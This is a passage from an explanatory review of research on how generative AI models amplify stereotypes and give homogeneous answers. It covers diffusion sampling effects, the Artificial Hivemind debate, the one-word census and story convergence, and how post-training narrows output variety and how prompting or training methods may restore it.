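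The number of denoising steps can also affect how skewed the images are. Roos and colleagues had Stable Diffusion 2.1 make portraits of a lawyer with between 6 and 250 steps. As the number of steps rose, the share of men went from 94.9% to 98.7%, so women went from about one lawyer in 20 to one in 77. A score for picture quality levelled off early while the share of men kept rising, so a user who chose the largest number of steps would get fewer women with little or no gain in quality.

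Roos and colleagues didn't work out how many of the lawyers in comparable training pictures were men, so they don't call the lawyer result amplification. If 99% were men, every setting they tried reduced the skew. They argue that using a very large number of steps comes closest to what the model has learned, because it solves the underlying equations most accurately. On that view, pictures made with few steps show less bias than the model learned.

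The effect also depends on the sampling method. With the standard method for this type of model, changing the number of steps did not amplify the bias in the face pictures. In the digit models, the number of steps mattered only when the software added fresh random noise during sampling.

Roos and colleagues offer two hypotheses for these results. The first is that taking few steps causes numerical errors early on, which push a picture off its usual path. Later steps repair the picture's quality but leave it less typical. The second is that most paths from noise to a finished picture lead to the common version, so adding fresh noise is more likely to move a picture onto a common path than off one. The second hypothesis can't explain the result for lawyers, because the effect appeared even when the software added no fresh noise. Neither hypothesis has been tested directly. Some evidence supports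 a weaker claim, that the bias is settled early. In the digit pictures, the background colour was recognisable while the image was still mostly noise, and fresh noise added near the end made no difference.

### Are models more stereotyped than people?

In-Mind's *Blaming the biased bot?* notes that there are no official statistics on character traits, so it is hard to tell whether a model that describes women as warm and men as competent is reflecting society's gender roles or making them worse. Researchers can instead compare how people and models respond to the same task.

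Wölfle and Schmuck (2026) did this for warmth and competence, the two traits in that example, by comparing ratings, stories and images from ChatGPT models with material from people. Lee reports in *Are Bots More Biased Than Humans?* that the models reproduced the stereotypical differences between women and men, and that these differences were larger than in the human material. Wölfle and Schmuck call the findings "alarming" and argue that correcting a model is not enough while its training data remains biased.

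*LLMs Amplify Gendered Empathy Stereotypes and Influence Major and Career Recommendations* also found a stereotype to be stronger in language models than in human participants, in this case that women are more empathetic than men. The difference held across six models for all three aspects of empathy tested: feeling others' emotions, paying attention to them and acting on them.

Stories about animals are a less clear case. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, had six models complete nearly 24,000 stories about talking animals whose gender the prompt left open. Only 2.2% of the characters were female, while 40.6% were male and most of the rest were neutral. People given the same prompts wrote more female characters, according to ScienceAlert. The results also varied by model. The University of Washington (2026) reports that 65% of GPT-5.1's characters were male, compared with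 12% of Olmo's, and that 85% of Olmo's were neutral.

The Olmo models often avoided gender by writing "the bird" or "it", so their result is hard to describe as an exaggerated preference for males. When they did choose a gender, though, it was male about 95% of the time. "They" appeared for a single animal only twice in the whole set, compared with about 3% of the human responses. Making characters neutral may have been an attempt at fairness, but it left hardly any female characters.

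A general weakness of comparisons with people is that people vary more than models do. A model that gives the most common answer will look more stereotyped than the people, even if it has learned only what they believe.

A model's ratings can also appear more stereotyped than people's only because they vary less. Researchers often divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. If people rate women 0.3 points warmer than men and their answers have a standard deviation of 1, the standardised difference is 0.3. A model with the same 0.3-point gap but a standard deviation of 0.3 would have a standardised difference of 1. To show that a model's stereotype is stronger than people's, a study also has to compare the raw gaps.

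### Which kinds of amplification are established?

The claim that sampling exaggerates what a model learned has the strongest support. For temperature, this follows mathematically when the choice is between two words. For guidance, Roos and colleagues observed it in models whose training data they knew exactly. There is much weaker evidence that learning itself exaggerates. When Seshadri and colleagues compared more closely matched examples, a gap of a few points remained, and some of that could come from the guidance, the text encoder or imperfect matching. All of this evidence comes from image models with public training data, and outsiders can't make the same comparison for commercial chatbots.

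It is well established that many models exaggerate the workforce's imbalances in many occupations, but some models reduce or reverse them. Language models also seem to produce stronger gender stereotypes than people do on several tasks, although part of that difference may come from a lack of variety in the models' output.

No known training method lets developers reliably choose the proportions they want in a model's outputs, and *Position* treats this as an open problem. A developer who wanted 48% of generated scientists to be women could put exactly that share in the training pictures and still get a different number, because the result also depends on how the captions mention gender and which guidance scale the user picks.

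## How conventional are the answers models give to open questions?

Models' answers vary less than people's do, even when a request has nothing to do with gender or race. For example, most chatbots compare time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it. The comparison is good, and a user who needs only one metaphor may be happy with it, but most of the many people who make similar requests get the same comparison.

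This sameness can take two forms. A single model may give much the same answer each time a user asks. Different models may also give the same answer as one another, so switching from ChatGPT to Gemini wouldn't get the user a different one. The first form can occur without the second, as it would if ten models each kept repeating a different metaphor.

### Measuring similarity and counting ideas

Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of answers, so researchers usually compare them with an *embedding model*, a program that turns each text into a long list of numbers. Each list can be treated as an arrow, and texts with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. The *cosine similarity* of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, with lists of only two numbers, the arrows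 (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1, so their similarity is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8.

Another method is to sort the answers by their main idea and calculate the *effective number* of ideas:

effective number = 2^H

H is the entropy, the same measure that van der Linden and colleagues applied to the generated workers. Suppose a model writes ten metaphors about time, and eight use a river, one uses a thief and one uses a weaver. The entropy is 0.92 and the effective number is 1.9, so the set has about as much variety as two equally common ideas. If all three ideas were equally common, the effective number would be 3.

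Average similarity can hide whether a set of answers contains one idea or several. Suppose two river metaphors have a similarity of 0.9, and two metaphors with different ideas have a similarity of 0.7. The ten answers form 45 pairs, 28 with the same idea and 17 with different ideas, so the average is 0.82. Ten rewordings of a single idea could have the same average.

### The "Artificial Hivemind"

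Much of the recent debate concerns *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 paper by Jiang, Chai and colleagues. They used GPT-4o to search a public collection of real chatbot conversations for queries with many reasonable answers, and found 26,070. More than half asked for creative writing, and 15% asked for help with brainstorming. They gave 100 of these queries to more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25. Each model answered each query 50 times at a temperature of 1, with the least likely words excluded at each step.

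The answers were similar both within and between models. In 79% of cases, one model's 50 answers to a query had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some answers from different models shared exact wording. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" to advertise a phone case, and two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

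The paper's main illustration is a chart of 1,250 metaphors about time, 50 from each of the 25 models. Jiang and colleagues described two clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver.

### One river and no second cluster

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) checked this description in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 mostly newer models. Jiang and colleagues also sent them 2,150 of the original responses, from 43 models, though not the exact set used for the chart. A language model read nearly all the responses and recorded what each one compared time to.

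| Time is compared to | 15 mostly newer models | 43 original models |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| A weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.3% |
| A sculptor | 18.4% | 1.3% |

The columns can add up to more than 100% because some responses offered several metaphors. In both sets, the river is by far the most common metaphor, and the weaver ranks third or lower. The original chart was misleading because it reduced a very long list of numbers to two dimensions. A chart of this type captures only about 18% of the variation in the 43 models' responses.

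This correction makes the models look more conventional, since one dominant metaphor is more conventional than two equally common ones. Among the 617 newer responses that offered a single metaphor, 85% used the river, and the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. However, time is an unusually strong example of conventional answers. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested eleven other topics, and the most common idea accounted for 68% of sampled responses about time but only 23% about nature and 24% about food.

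#### Similar compared with what?

Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the comparison that makes a similarity of 0.8 look high. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity between responses to different prompts, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. One response might be a blurb for an invented religion, and the other an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any two sensible answers to the same question would be more similar than that, whether people or models wrote them, because they share a topic and much of their vocabulary.

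A harder comparison is between two answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. In the original responses, these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, depending on how Schaeffer and colleagues grouped the answers by idea. A score above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers share an idea.

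A shared topic explains only part of the similarity between answers. Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of same-prompt pairs from one model scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas.

The original study had a similar problem. It took the 50 most similar answers to each query and found that they came from about eight models on average. That number would be one if each model's answers were distinct from every other model's, and about 22 if the models were indistinguishable, but nobody knows what it would be for 25 independent writers.

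Neither paper shows that models are less varied than people. A model that nearly always compares time to a river might have lost the variety in its training data, or it might be writing what most people would write, since the comparison is at least as old as Heraclitus. Answers to the same prompts from a matched sample of people would help distinguish these explanations. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect such answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions. A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* accepts part of the criticism, describing the unrelated pairs as a reference for the scale and "not a matched baseline".

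### The same prompts, answered by people

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, October 2026) provides a partial human baseline. It used 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages from a dataset in which volunteers had written replies, usually about three per prompt. Twenty-three downloadable models then answered each prompt 50 times.

| Two answers to the same prompt from | Average similarity |
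|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

The fairest comparison is between different models and different people, because nobody can answer a question 50 times without remembering the earlier answers. The gap between these two groups is 0.093, less than half the gap between one model and a group of people. It appeared in every one of the 13 languages except Basque. The models are relatively weak in Basque, and some of the smallest produced incoherent text that scored as varied under the embedding model.

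Length could explain part of the gap, since the models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers'. Davey and colleagues checked this by cutting answers to 500 characters, and the gap between one model and a group of people hardly changed. They did not repeat the check for different models, and they did not test any closed commercial models. Three people per prompt are also too few to show the full range of what people would write. Even so, their study is the best evidence so far that the similarity comes from more than the shared question.

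Giving the model a different identity for each answer does not seem to make its answers as varied as people's. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) collected metaphors from people, then built a simulated persona for each participant from details such as age, education and first language. The metaphors models wrote as these personas were less varied than those from any of the human groups. Higher temperatures brought the models closer to human variety but made the text less fluent.

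### Name a tree

One-word answers avoid the problems with embeddings because two words either match or they don't. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) collected such answers from 44 models in July 2026 and had expanded to 105 models by October. It used 96 simple prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Each model normally answered each prompt eight times, in separate conversations at a requested temperature of 1.

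In 28 of the 96 categories, one word accounted for at least 80% of the models' combined answers. Oak made up 95% of the trees, hammer 95% of the tools, and rose 92% of the flowers. The instruction "Pick a word" allowed any word in English, but 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Answers in some categories were much more varied. Honesty was the most common virtue, with only 23% of the answers.

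Oak was just as common when Parikh let the models reply at any length, so the one-word limit did not cause the agreement on trees. Models that avoided the most common answer also tended to agree on the second choice. When they didn't name ketchup as a condiment, they named mustard 91% of the time.

Parikh scored each model by how unexpected its answers were, given the other models' answers. The score is the average of −log₂ p, where p is roughly the share of the other models' answers that match. An answer that matches half of them scores 1 bit, and one that matches an eighth scores 3 bits. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most conventional model, with 1.00, and Microsoft's Phi-4 was the least, with 5.30. A model can give the same answer every time and still differ from most others. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese in all eight runs, while most other models usually named cheddar.

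Newer models are not consistently more or less conventional. Successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models moved toward the common answers, but several of Anthropic's fifth-generation models moved away from them. Parikh found no clear overall trend when comparing only models of a similar size class.

#### Is oak what people would say?

For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models with published records of what people name first. The most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers on average but 36% of people's. For example, 31% of people named oak first when asked for a tree. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories.

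Pooling eight answers from each model could distort this comparison, so Parikh also gave each model a single vote in the 14 categories with complete human data. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for people. The people were American undergraduates in about 2004, and a broader group would probably have varied more. The students had also listed as many examples as they could, whereas the models gave only one.

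The models and people shared a top answer in only five of those 14 categories. Two-thirds of the students named the United States when asked for a country, but the models named it only twice in 820 answers. Similarly, 14% of people named orange as their first fruit, but it appeared only three times in the models' 828 answers.

The models also don't simply choose the most common word in written English. "Potato" is more frequent than "carrot", but carrot made up 92% of the vegetables and potato less than 1%. Of the 122 different words that models gave for "Pick a word", "serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency. This complicates the idea that clichés and stereotypes both come from returning whatever is most common in the training data. The output is concentrated, but word frequency doesn't predict which answers will dominate. Similarly, the models made most of the generated chefs women, although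 most real chefs are men. Counting single words is only a rough test, however, because the relevant count may be how often a word appears as the answer to a similar question, which Parikh did not measure across the models' training data.

### The average story

A short story gives a model far more room to vary than a single word. For *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) collected popular stories of 200 to 300 words from a Reddit forum where people respond to writing prompts. They chose pairs of stories posted within 15 minutes of each other, so that neither writer was likely to have copied the other. Ten models then wrote stories for the same 44 prompts.

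To compare the plots, the researchers gave a judge a reference story and two others, and asked which of the two had a plot more like the reference. Human judges did this for 100 groups of three stories and agreed with each other 86% of the time. When the reference came from one model, they chose a story by a different model over a human one in 91% of judgments.

An automatic method that agreed with the human judges 82% of the time was then used on more than 50,000 groups. For nearly all of the larger models, when the reference and one of the other two stories came from the same model, the method picked that story as closer to the reference between 80% and 90% of the time. When the reference and one of the others were by people, it picked the human story only 30.8% of the time, so a person's story usually had more in common with a model's story than with another person's.

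This can result from a lack of variety in the models' stories, as well as from models writing as people do. Suppose every story is a point on a map, and people's stories are scattered around a centre. The average squared distance between two people's stories is twice the average squared distance from one person's story to the centre. If a model always wrote the central story, that story would therefore tend to be closer to people's stories than they are to one another. D K and Hatzel interpret their results this way, especially for the large commercial models, which they describe as converging on a "mean" narrative.

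The 30.8% figure depends on which models are in the comparison. In a separate test with only small OLMo models, whose stories were less like human ones, the figure was 50%. The human stories were popular posts from one forum, and other writers' stories might resemble each other more or less than these do.

### When the usual answer is the right one

A conventional answer can still be a good one. D K and Hatzel note that readers often find stories by the best models more pleasing than human ones, and a river may be the right example for a teacher explaining metaphors to a class. The lack of variety, like the bias in the pictures of nurses, is a property of the whole set of answers, so an individual user may be satisfied with the one they get.

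The answers to many requests, such as a question about the capital of France, should not vary. But a factual question can have more than one good answer if it is ambiguous. Dhingra gives the example of "Who was the President of the United States in 2025?" The answer could be Joe Biden or Donald Trump, depending on the date, so a model that always names only one of them leaves out a correct answer.

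An unusual answer can also be wrong. Nearly a third of Phi-4's answers in the census were words that no other model gave. Parikh checked 22 of them by hand and found that 15 were valid. Most of the other seven didn't fit the category; for example, Phi-4 gave "barometer" as a type of weather. Parikh therefore warns that a high score is "not a virtue" where there is a right answer or where people mostly agree.

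Conventional answers are less suitable when the user asks for something unusual. Parikh prompted the 44 models from the earlier census with "Name an unusual fruit". They named 12 fruits, compared with 4 when the prompt only asked for a fruit, but 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. Either would suit someone who wanted a single suggestion, but a writer looking for a fruit that readers wouldn't expect would probably have to ask again.

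## Why does training favor the typical answer, and can that be undone?

Assistants such as ChatGPT give less varied answers than the base models they come from, so much of the sameness described in the previous section seems to come from post-training, when developers train a model on example answers and then on people's preferences. Researchers disagree about which part of post-training reduces variety the most, and about whether a better prompt can restore it.

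### Raters prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that training favors typical answers because of how human raters compare answers. Psychologists have found that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge easily read text as truer and better. Raters may therefore choose the more conventional of two equally good answers, a tendency Zhang and colleagues call *typicality bias*.

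Preference training turns the raters' judgments into a score, called the reward. With typicality bias, the reward for an answer is:

reward = quality + α × log(base probability)

The base probability is how likely the base model was to give that answer, which serves as a measure of how typical the answer is. α is the weight raters give to typicality. If α is 0, they judge only quality.

Training doesn't simply maximize the reward, because a model that did so could drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

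average reward − β × KL(new model, base model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is 0 when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. β sets the strength of the penalty. A standard result gives the distribution that makes this total as large as possible:

new probability ∝ base probability × e^(reward/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", since the probabilities still have to add up to 1. The typicality term contributes e^((α/β) × log(base probability)), which is the base probability raised to the power α/β. Multiplying this by the base probability already in the formula gives:

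new probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + α/β) × e^(quality/β)

Suppose a base model compares time to a river 60% of the time and to a thief 40% of the time, and both metaphors are equally good. If α is 0.4 and β is 0.1, the power is 5. The odds in favor of the river rise from 1.5 to 1 to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, so the trained model uses the river about 88% of the time. With a stronger penalty of β = 0.4, the power is 2 and the model uses the river about 69% of the time. Among equally good answers, a power of 5 has the same effect as sampling the base model at a temperature of 0.2, except that the sharpening is built into the trained model.

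The same formula would sharpen a stereotype. If a base model made a nurse a woman in 85% of stories and raters thought the stories equally good, a power of 2 would raise the share to 97%. (The 85% is made up, and the calculation treats "a woman" and "a man" as the only two answers.)

To check whether raters have this preference, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, and chance is very unlikely to explain either.

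This is good evidence that the ratings favor typical text, but not that raters like familiarity for its own sake. Text that is easy for a model to predict may also be clearer or better organized, and raters could fairly call it helpful for those reasons. The effect on variety would be much the same either way, because the formula only requires the reward to rise with the base probability. The size of the effect is harder to predict, because the estimates of α use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. Substituting 0.57 for α in the formula therefore wouldn't give the power for a real assistant.

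### Small differences in reward

Training can narrow a model's answers even if raters have no taste for the familiar. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same standard result and compare two answers, A and B:

new odds of A over B = base odds × e^((reward of A − reward of B)/β)

Suppose the base model is equally likely to write either of two stories, which get rewards of 0.9 and 0.8. With β = 0.1, training makes the better story e¹ (about 2.7) times as likely as the other, so the model still writes the other 27% of the time. But GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value of β, which makes the better story e¹⁰⁰ (more than 10⁴³) times as likely. A perfectly trained model would then almost never write the other story, although few readers could reliably tell a story with a reward of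 0.9 from one with a reward of 0.8.

Equal rewards avoid this effect but don't add variety. In mathematics, developers often give every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer 0. The relative odds of two correct answers, such as a usual proof and an unusual one, then stay as they were in the base model, whatever the value of β.

In practice, training can narrow answers further than this. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small language model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. All but one of the ordinary training runs ended with a model that produced only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the base model already favored. Equal rewards should preserve the base model's odds, so the training process itself probably caused some of the narrowing.

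In the formula, a stronger KL penalty protects variety, although the paper's title makes the penalty sound like the cause of the problem. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the goal of maximizing the average reward. Without a penalty, the best strategy is to give the highest-scoring answer every time, and the penalty only limits how closely the model follows that strategy. The two arguments are compatible because both imply that training with a weak penalty pushes the model toward a narrow set of answers. Both describe the end point of perfect training, and developers usually stop well before that.

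### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

If preferences and rewards were the main cause, most of the variety should disappear when developers train on them. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested this on Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. They compared three versions made from the same base model:

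- *Think* learned from about 2.3 million worked answers by two other AI models, then from preferences, then from rewards.
- *Instruct* went through the same three stages, but its example answers came from a wider range of sources.
- *RL-Zero* skipped the examples and preferences and learned only from rewards.

Each model answered every prompt 16 times across 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, programming and stories. The table shows how much variety in meaning each stage removed or restored, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

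| Version | Example answers | Preferences | Rewards | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of diversity came before it was trained on preferences, so typicality bias among raters can't directly explain that loss. The bias may have contributed indirectly, since the models that wrote the training examples had been through post-training themselves, but that is speculation. The figures in *Verbalized Sampling* show a similar pattern for poems by Tulu 3, a larger open model. The diversity score fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after training on examples, and then to 10.8% after training on preferences. About 70% of the total loss came before preference training, the stage that Zhang and colleagues emphasize.

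The stage at which variety disappears seems to depend on the data. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's early loss to its narrow set of examples, all written by two models. Instruct kept more variety at that stage but lost more during training on preferences, and the two versions ended up with nearly the same amount. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's training began from the Think model that had already learned from examples, so Instruct's broader data had to restore some of the variety that Think had lost.

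RL-Zero is hard to reconcile with the arguments about rewards. It was trained without a KL penalty, so in theory its output should have lost the most variety, yet it kept 93% of the base model's. Its training may have stopped far from the theoretical end point. RL-Zero was also much less capable than Think, solving between 50% and 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with Think's 93%.

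#### Better stories, less variety

The trade-off between quality and variety was sharpest for stories. Think and Instruct both beat the base model in more than 97% of comparisons, but the variety of their stories fell by 63%, from an effective 6.9 different stories among the 16 to about 2.6. The wording became more varied over the same training, so measuring vocabulary alone would have missed the loss. RL-Zero kept all of its variety but won only about half of its comparisons. GPT-4.1 mini judged the comparisons and may itself be biased toward conventional stories.

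Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping. If a model makes ten different mistakes on a programming problem, its output is varied, but training should remove those mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the loss remained when they looked only at correct answers. It was less than 10% for one set of programming problems and 83% for a test of following exact instructions. On questions about contested values, where people have good reason to differ, Think lost 78% of its variety.

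All of these models have about seven billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. Larger models may lose more variety. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compared base models and assistants of up to 72 billion parameters on stories that began "Once upon a time". Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger assistants generally wrote less varied ones. Karouzos and colleagues also used a single temperature, 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1. At 1, the base model would probably have been more varied, and the measured loss larger.

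### Describing a spread of answers without producing it

Post-training doesn't seem to erase a model's information about the alternatives. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 separate conversations, but gave the right percentages when asked to describe the distribution.

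It also failed when it had no percentages to follow. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of conversations. When the prompt ruled out 42, it chose 37 in 52%. Models from five other families also had favorites, but most of them preferred a different number, so the repetition was mostly within each model rather than across models.

Jang and colleagues measured the error as the share of answers that would have to change to match the target. For example, answering A every time when the target is 70% A gives an error of 0.3. They tried eight prompts that asked for one answer at a time, including some with worked examples, step-by-step reasoning or a warning about the bias. The average error stayed between 0.43 and 0.52. Asking for a list of answers, or for the probabilities, reduced it to 0.03.

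That contrast exaggerates the model's knowledge, since the prompt had already stated the target and the model only had to repeat it in another form. A harder test used 100 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. GPT-4o answered each one as 100 invented people with different demographic traits, and the error against the real results was 0.46. Asking it once what percentage of the whole population would choose each answer reduced the error to 0.22, which is still far from accurate.

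In a further test, the model answered the same question 50 times as the same invented person, and in 57% of cases it gave the same answer every time. The prompt specified only six traits, such as age, education and party. People who share all six still disagree with one another, so the answers would be expected to vary even if each real person always answered the same way.

This failure also grows with post-training. In three families of models with seven or eight billion parameters, the error was about 0.2 for each base model and between 0.34 and 0.54 for the assistant made from it. One of the three, Mistral, reportedly had no training on human preferences, which is further evidence that preferences aren't the only cause. Jang and colleagues also added different fractions of the post-training changes to a base model, and the error grew with the fraction added. Extra pretraining on ordinary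 text and code had no such effect.

The difference between describing and sampling probably also helps explain why the tables of instructors in the section on text were more balanced than profiles written one at a time.

### Raising the temperature

A higher temperature makes unlikely words more likely, but it is a poor remedy once post-training has made the odds extreme. On some of the targets that Jang and colleagues used, GPT-4o's first choice was more than a million times as likely as its second. At the service's maximum temperature of 2, the odds would still be about a thousand to one. Restoring a 70/30 split would take a temperature of nearly 17.

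Raising the temperature has more effect on open-ended writing, because a story has many points where the odds are less extreme. Even so, Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that assistants' answers remained similar in meaning at high temperatures. They attribute part of this similarity to the hidden markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's, which seem to prompt a narrow style of answer. Higher temperatures also made metaphors less fluent in the comparison with human writers described earlier.

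### Asking for several answers

Asking for a list works better, and any user can do it. The most typical answer to "Tell me a joke about coffee" is one particular joke, but the most typical answer to "Tell me five jokes about coffee" is a list of five different jokes, so even a model that always gives the typical answer has to produce some variety.

Zhang and colleagues go further and ask for a probability with each answer, as in "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". They call this *verbalized sampling*. They argue that the typical response to such a request is a distribution close to the one the base model learned. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 usually named California or Texas when asked directly for a US state. When it was asked for states with probabilities, the probabilities it gave were close to how often each state appears in a public collection of pretraining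 text.

On poems, stories and jokes, the method scored 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as direct requests on automatic measures of diversity. Human raters also compared pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

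For jokes, a plain list achieved over 90% of the improvement. For stories it achieved almost none, so the probabilities seem to have mattered there. The probabilities also helped a little when the researchers used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write math practice problems for training smaller models. The smaller models averaged 36.1% on standard tests when the problems came from lists with probabilities, 34.3% when they came from plain lists, and 30.6% when the two larger models wrote them one at a time.

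Other results suggest that asking for a list accounts for much of the improvement, even without probabilities. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, compared several ways of wording a request and got the most varied answers by asking for all the answers in a single prompt. In the experiment by Jang and colleagues, a plain list and a request for probabilities had the same error of 0.03. That task was much simpler than writing a story or a poem, where the probabilities may still help.

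Zhang and colleagues found that quality falls if the list is too long, and that even short lists reduce quality more in smaller models than in larger ones. The larger models they tested also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as the smaller ones. A user who wants only one story has to read five, unless the software picks one at random and hides the rest.

#### Changing the model or the wording

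Switching models can also help, although different models often agree. Liu and colleagues collected 50 answers per question from each of 18 open models. They scored each model by adding up the quality scores of its distinct answers and dividing by the best possible total. On a set of real user requests, the best single model was a version of OLMo 2 with only one billion parameters, which scored 23.8%. Its answers were often different but of fairly low quality. Choosing the best model separately for each question would have scored 33.0%, but a program they trained to predict the best model reached only 26.3%.

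Jang and colleagues suggest varying the prompt when an application needs a separate answer from each simulated person. They shuffled the answer options, rephrased the question and moved the description of the person within the prompt. This reduced the error on the opinion polls from 0.46 to 0.36 without any extra requests. Changing only the spacing, punctuation and opening words had almost no effect. On open-ended survey questions, rephrasing alone multiplied the effective number of answers by about 2.7 on average.

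### Is prompting enough?

*Artificial Hivemind* concludes that lasting solutions have to come from training. It reports that min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, left most of the similarity in place. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling method isn't evidence about whether prompts can help. They add that min-p's developers tested it with human raters, and the results don't show that it increases variety.

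Schaeffer and colleagues then tried five new wordings of the request for a metaphor, on 12 topics and 15 models. One told the model to act as a poet known for startling images, and another told it to guess what most models would write and do something else. All five made the answers more varied, as measured by embeddings. In a smaller check, a language model sorted the answers by their main idea. Under the strongest wordings, the most common idea's share of the answers the model could classify fell from 48% to about 35%.

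The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The share of answers that the language model could not classify rose from 20% to around 40%. Some of these may contain new ideas, while others may just be obscure. The experiment therefore shows that a prompt can make the most common answer less frequent, but not that it gives the user many more ideas to choose from.

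Karouzos and colleagues also conclude that nothing done after training can fix the problem by itself. Their evidence is narrow. They made Think answer without its usual written reasoning, which brought back almost none of the lost variety, but they didn't test lists, rewording or higher temperatures.

Springer and colleagues provide better evidence that prompting doesn't fully restore variety. They asked assistants to brainstorm before writing, or to write several different stories in one conversation. Both methods increased variety, the second more than the first, but the assistants remained less varied than their base models. Verbalized sampling likewise recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety in Tulu 3's poems, compared with about a quarter for direct requests.

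Whether that is enough depends on the goal. Recovering all of a base model's variety would not be an improvement, because it includes stories that are off topic or badly written. A list is probably enough for someone who wants ten ideas for a birthday party, but it helps much less when millions of people each ask for one idea and never see the others. A company could add the extra instructions to their prompts automatically, without retraining the model.

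### Changing the training

Developers can also try to prevent the loss of variety. Springer and colleagues separate choosing what to write about from writing it well. During pretraining, they put a short note before each document, giving its topic, type and main characters or places. The model learns to write such notes itself, and they are as varied as the pretraining text. In post-training, it learns to write a good answer that fits a given note, but the procedure doesn't adjust how it chooses the notes. When a user asks for a story, the model first writes a note and then a story that fits it.

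On stories, this method closed about 85% of the gap between an ordinary assistant and its base model. The largest model in that comparison had only 2.5 billion parameters. The method also requires annotated pretraining data, so a company can't simply add it to a finished assistant.

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward by giving every answer above a quality threshold a bonus, which is larger the less likely the base model was to write that answer. The bonus exactly cancels the base model's preferences, so perfect training would make all good answers equally likely. In the experiment with the numbers 1 and 2, many runs produced both about equally often. The results for ordinary chat requests were mixed. One version of the method raised the average number of distinct answers from 3.9 to 4.6, but an embedding-based measure of variety hardly changed. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level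 Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a related change, dividing each reward by the probability of the answer so that a common answer receives a smaller reward each time.

Ordinary training on examples can restore variety too, if the examples are varied enough. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four small assistants on real people's answers to three large opinion surveys. They measured how often two answers to the same question match, then divided the model's match rate by people's. If people split 70/30 between two answers, two people's answers match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If a model always gives the same answer, its answers match 100% of the time, so its ratio is 1.7. A ratio of 1 means the right amount of variety, and a lower ratio means too much.

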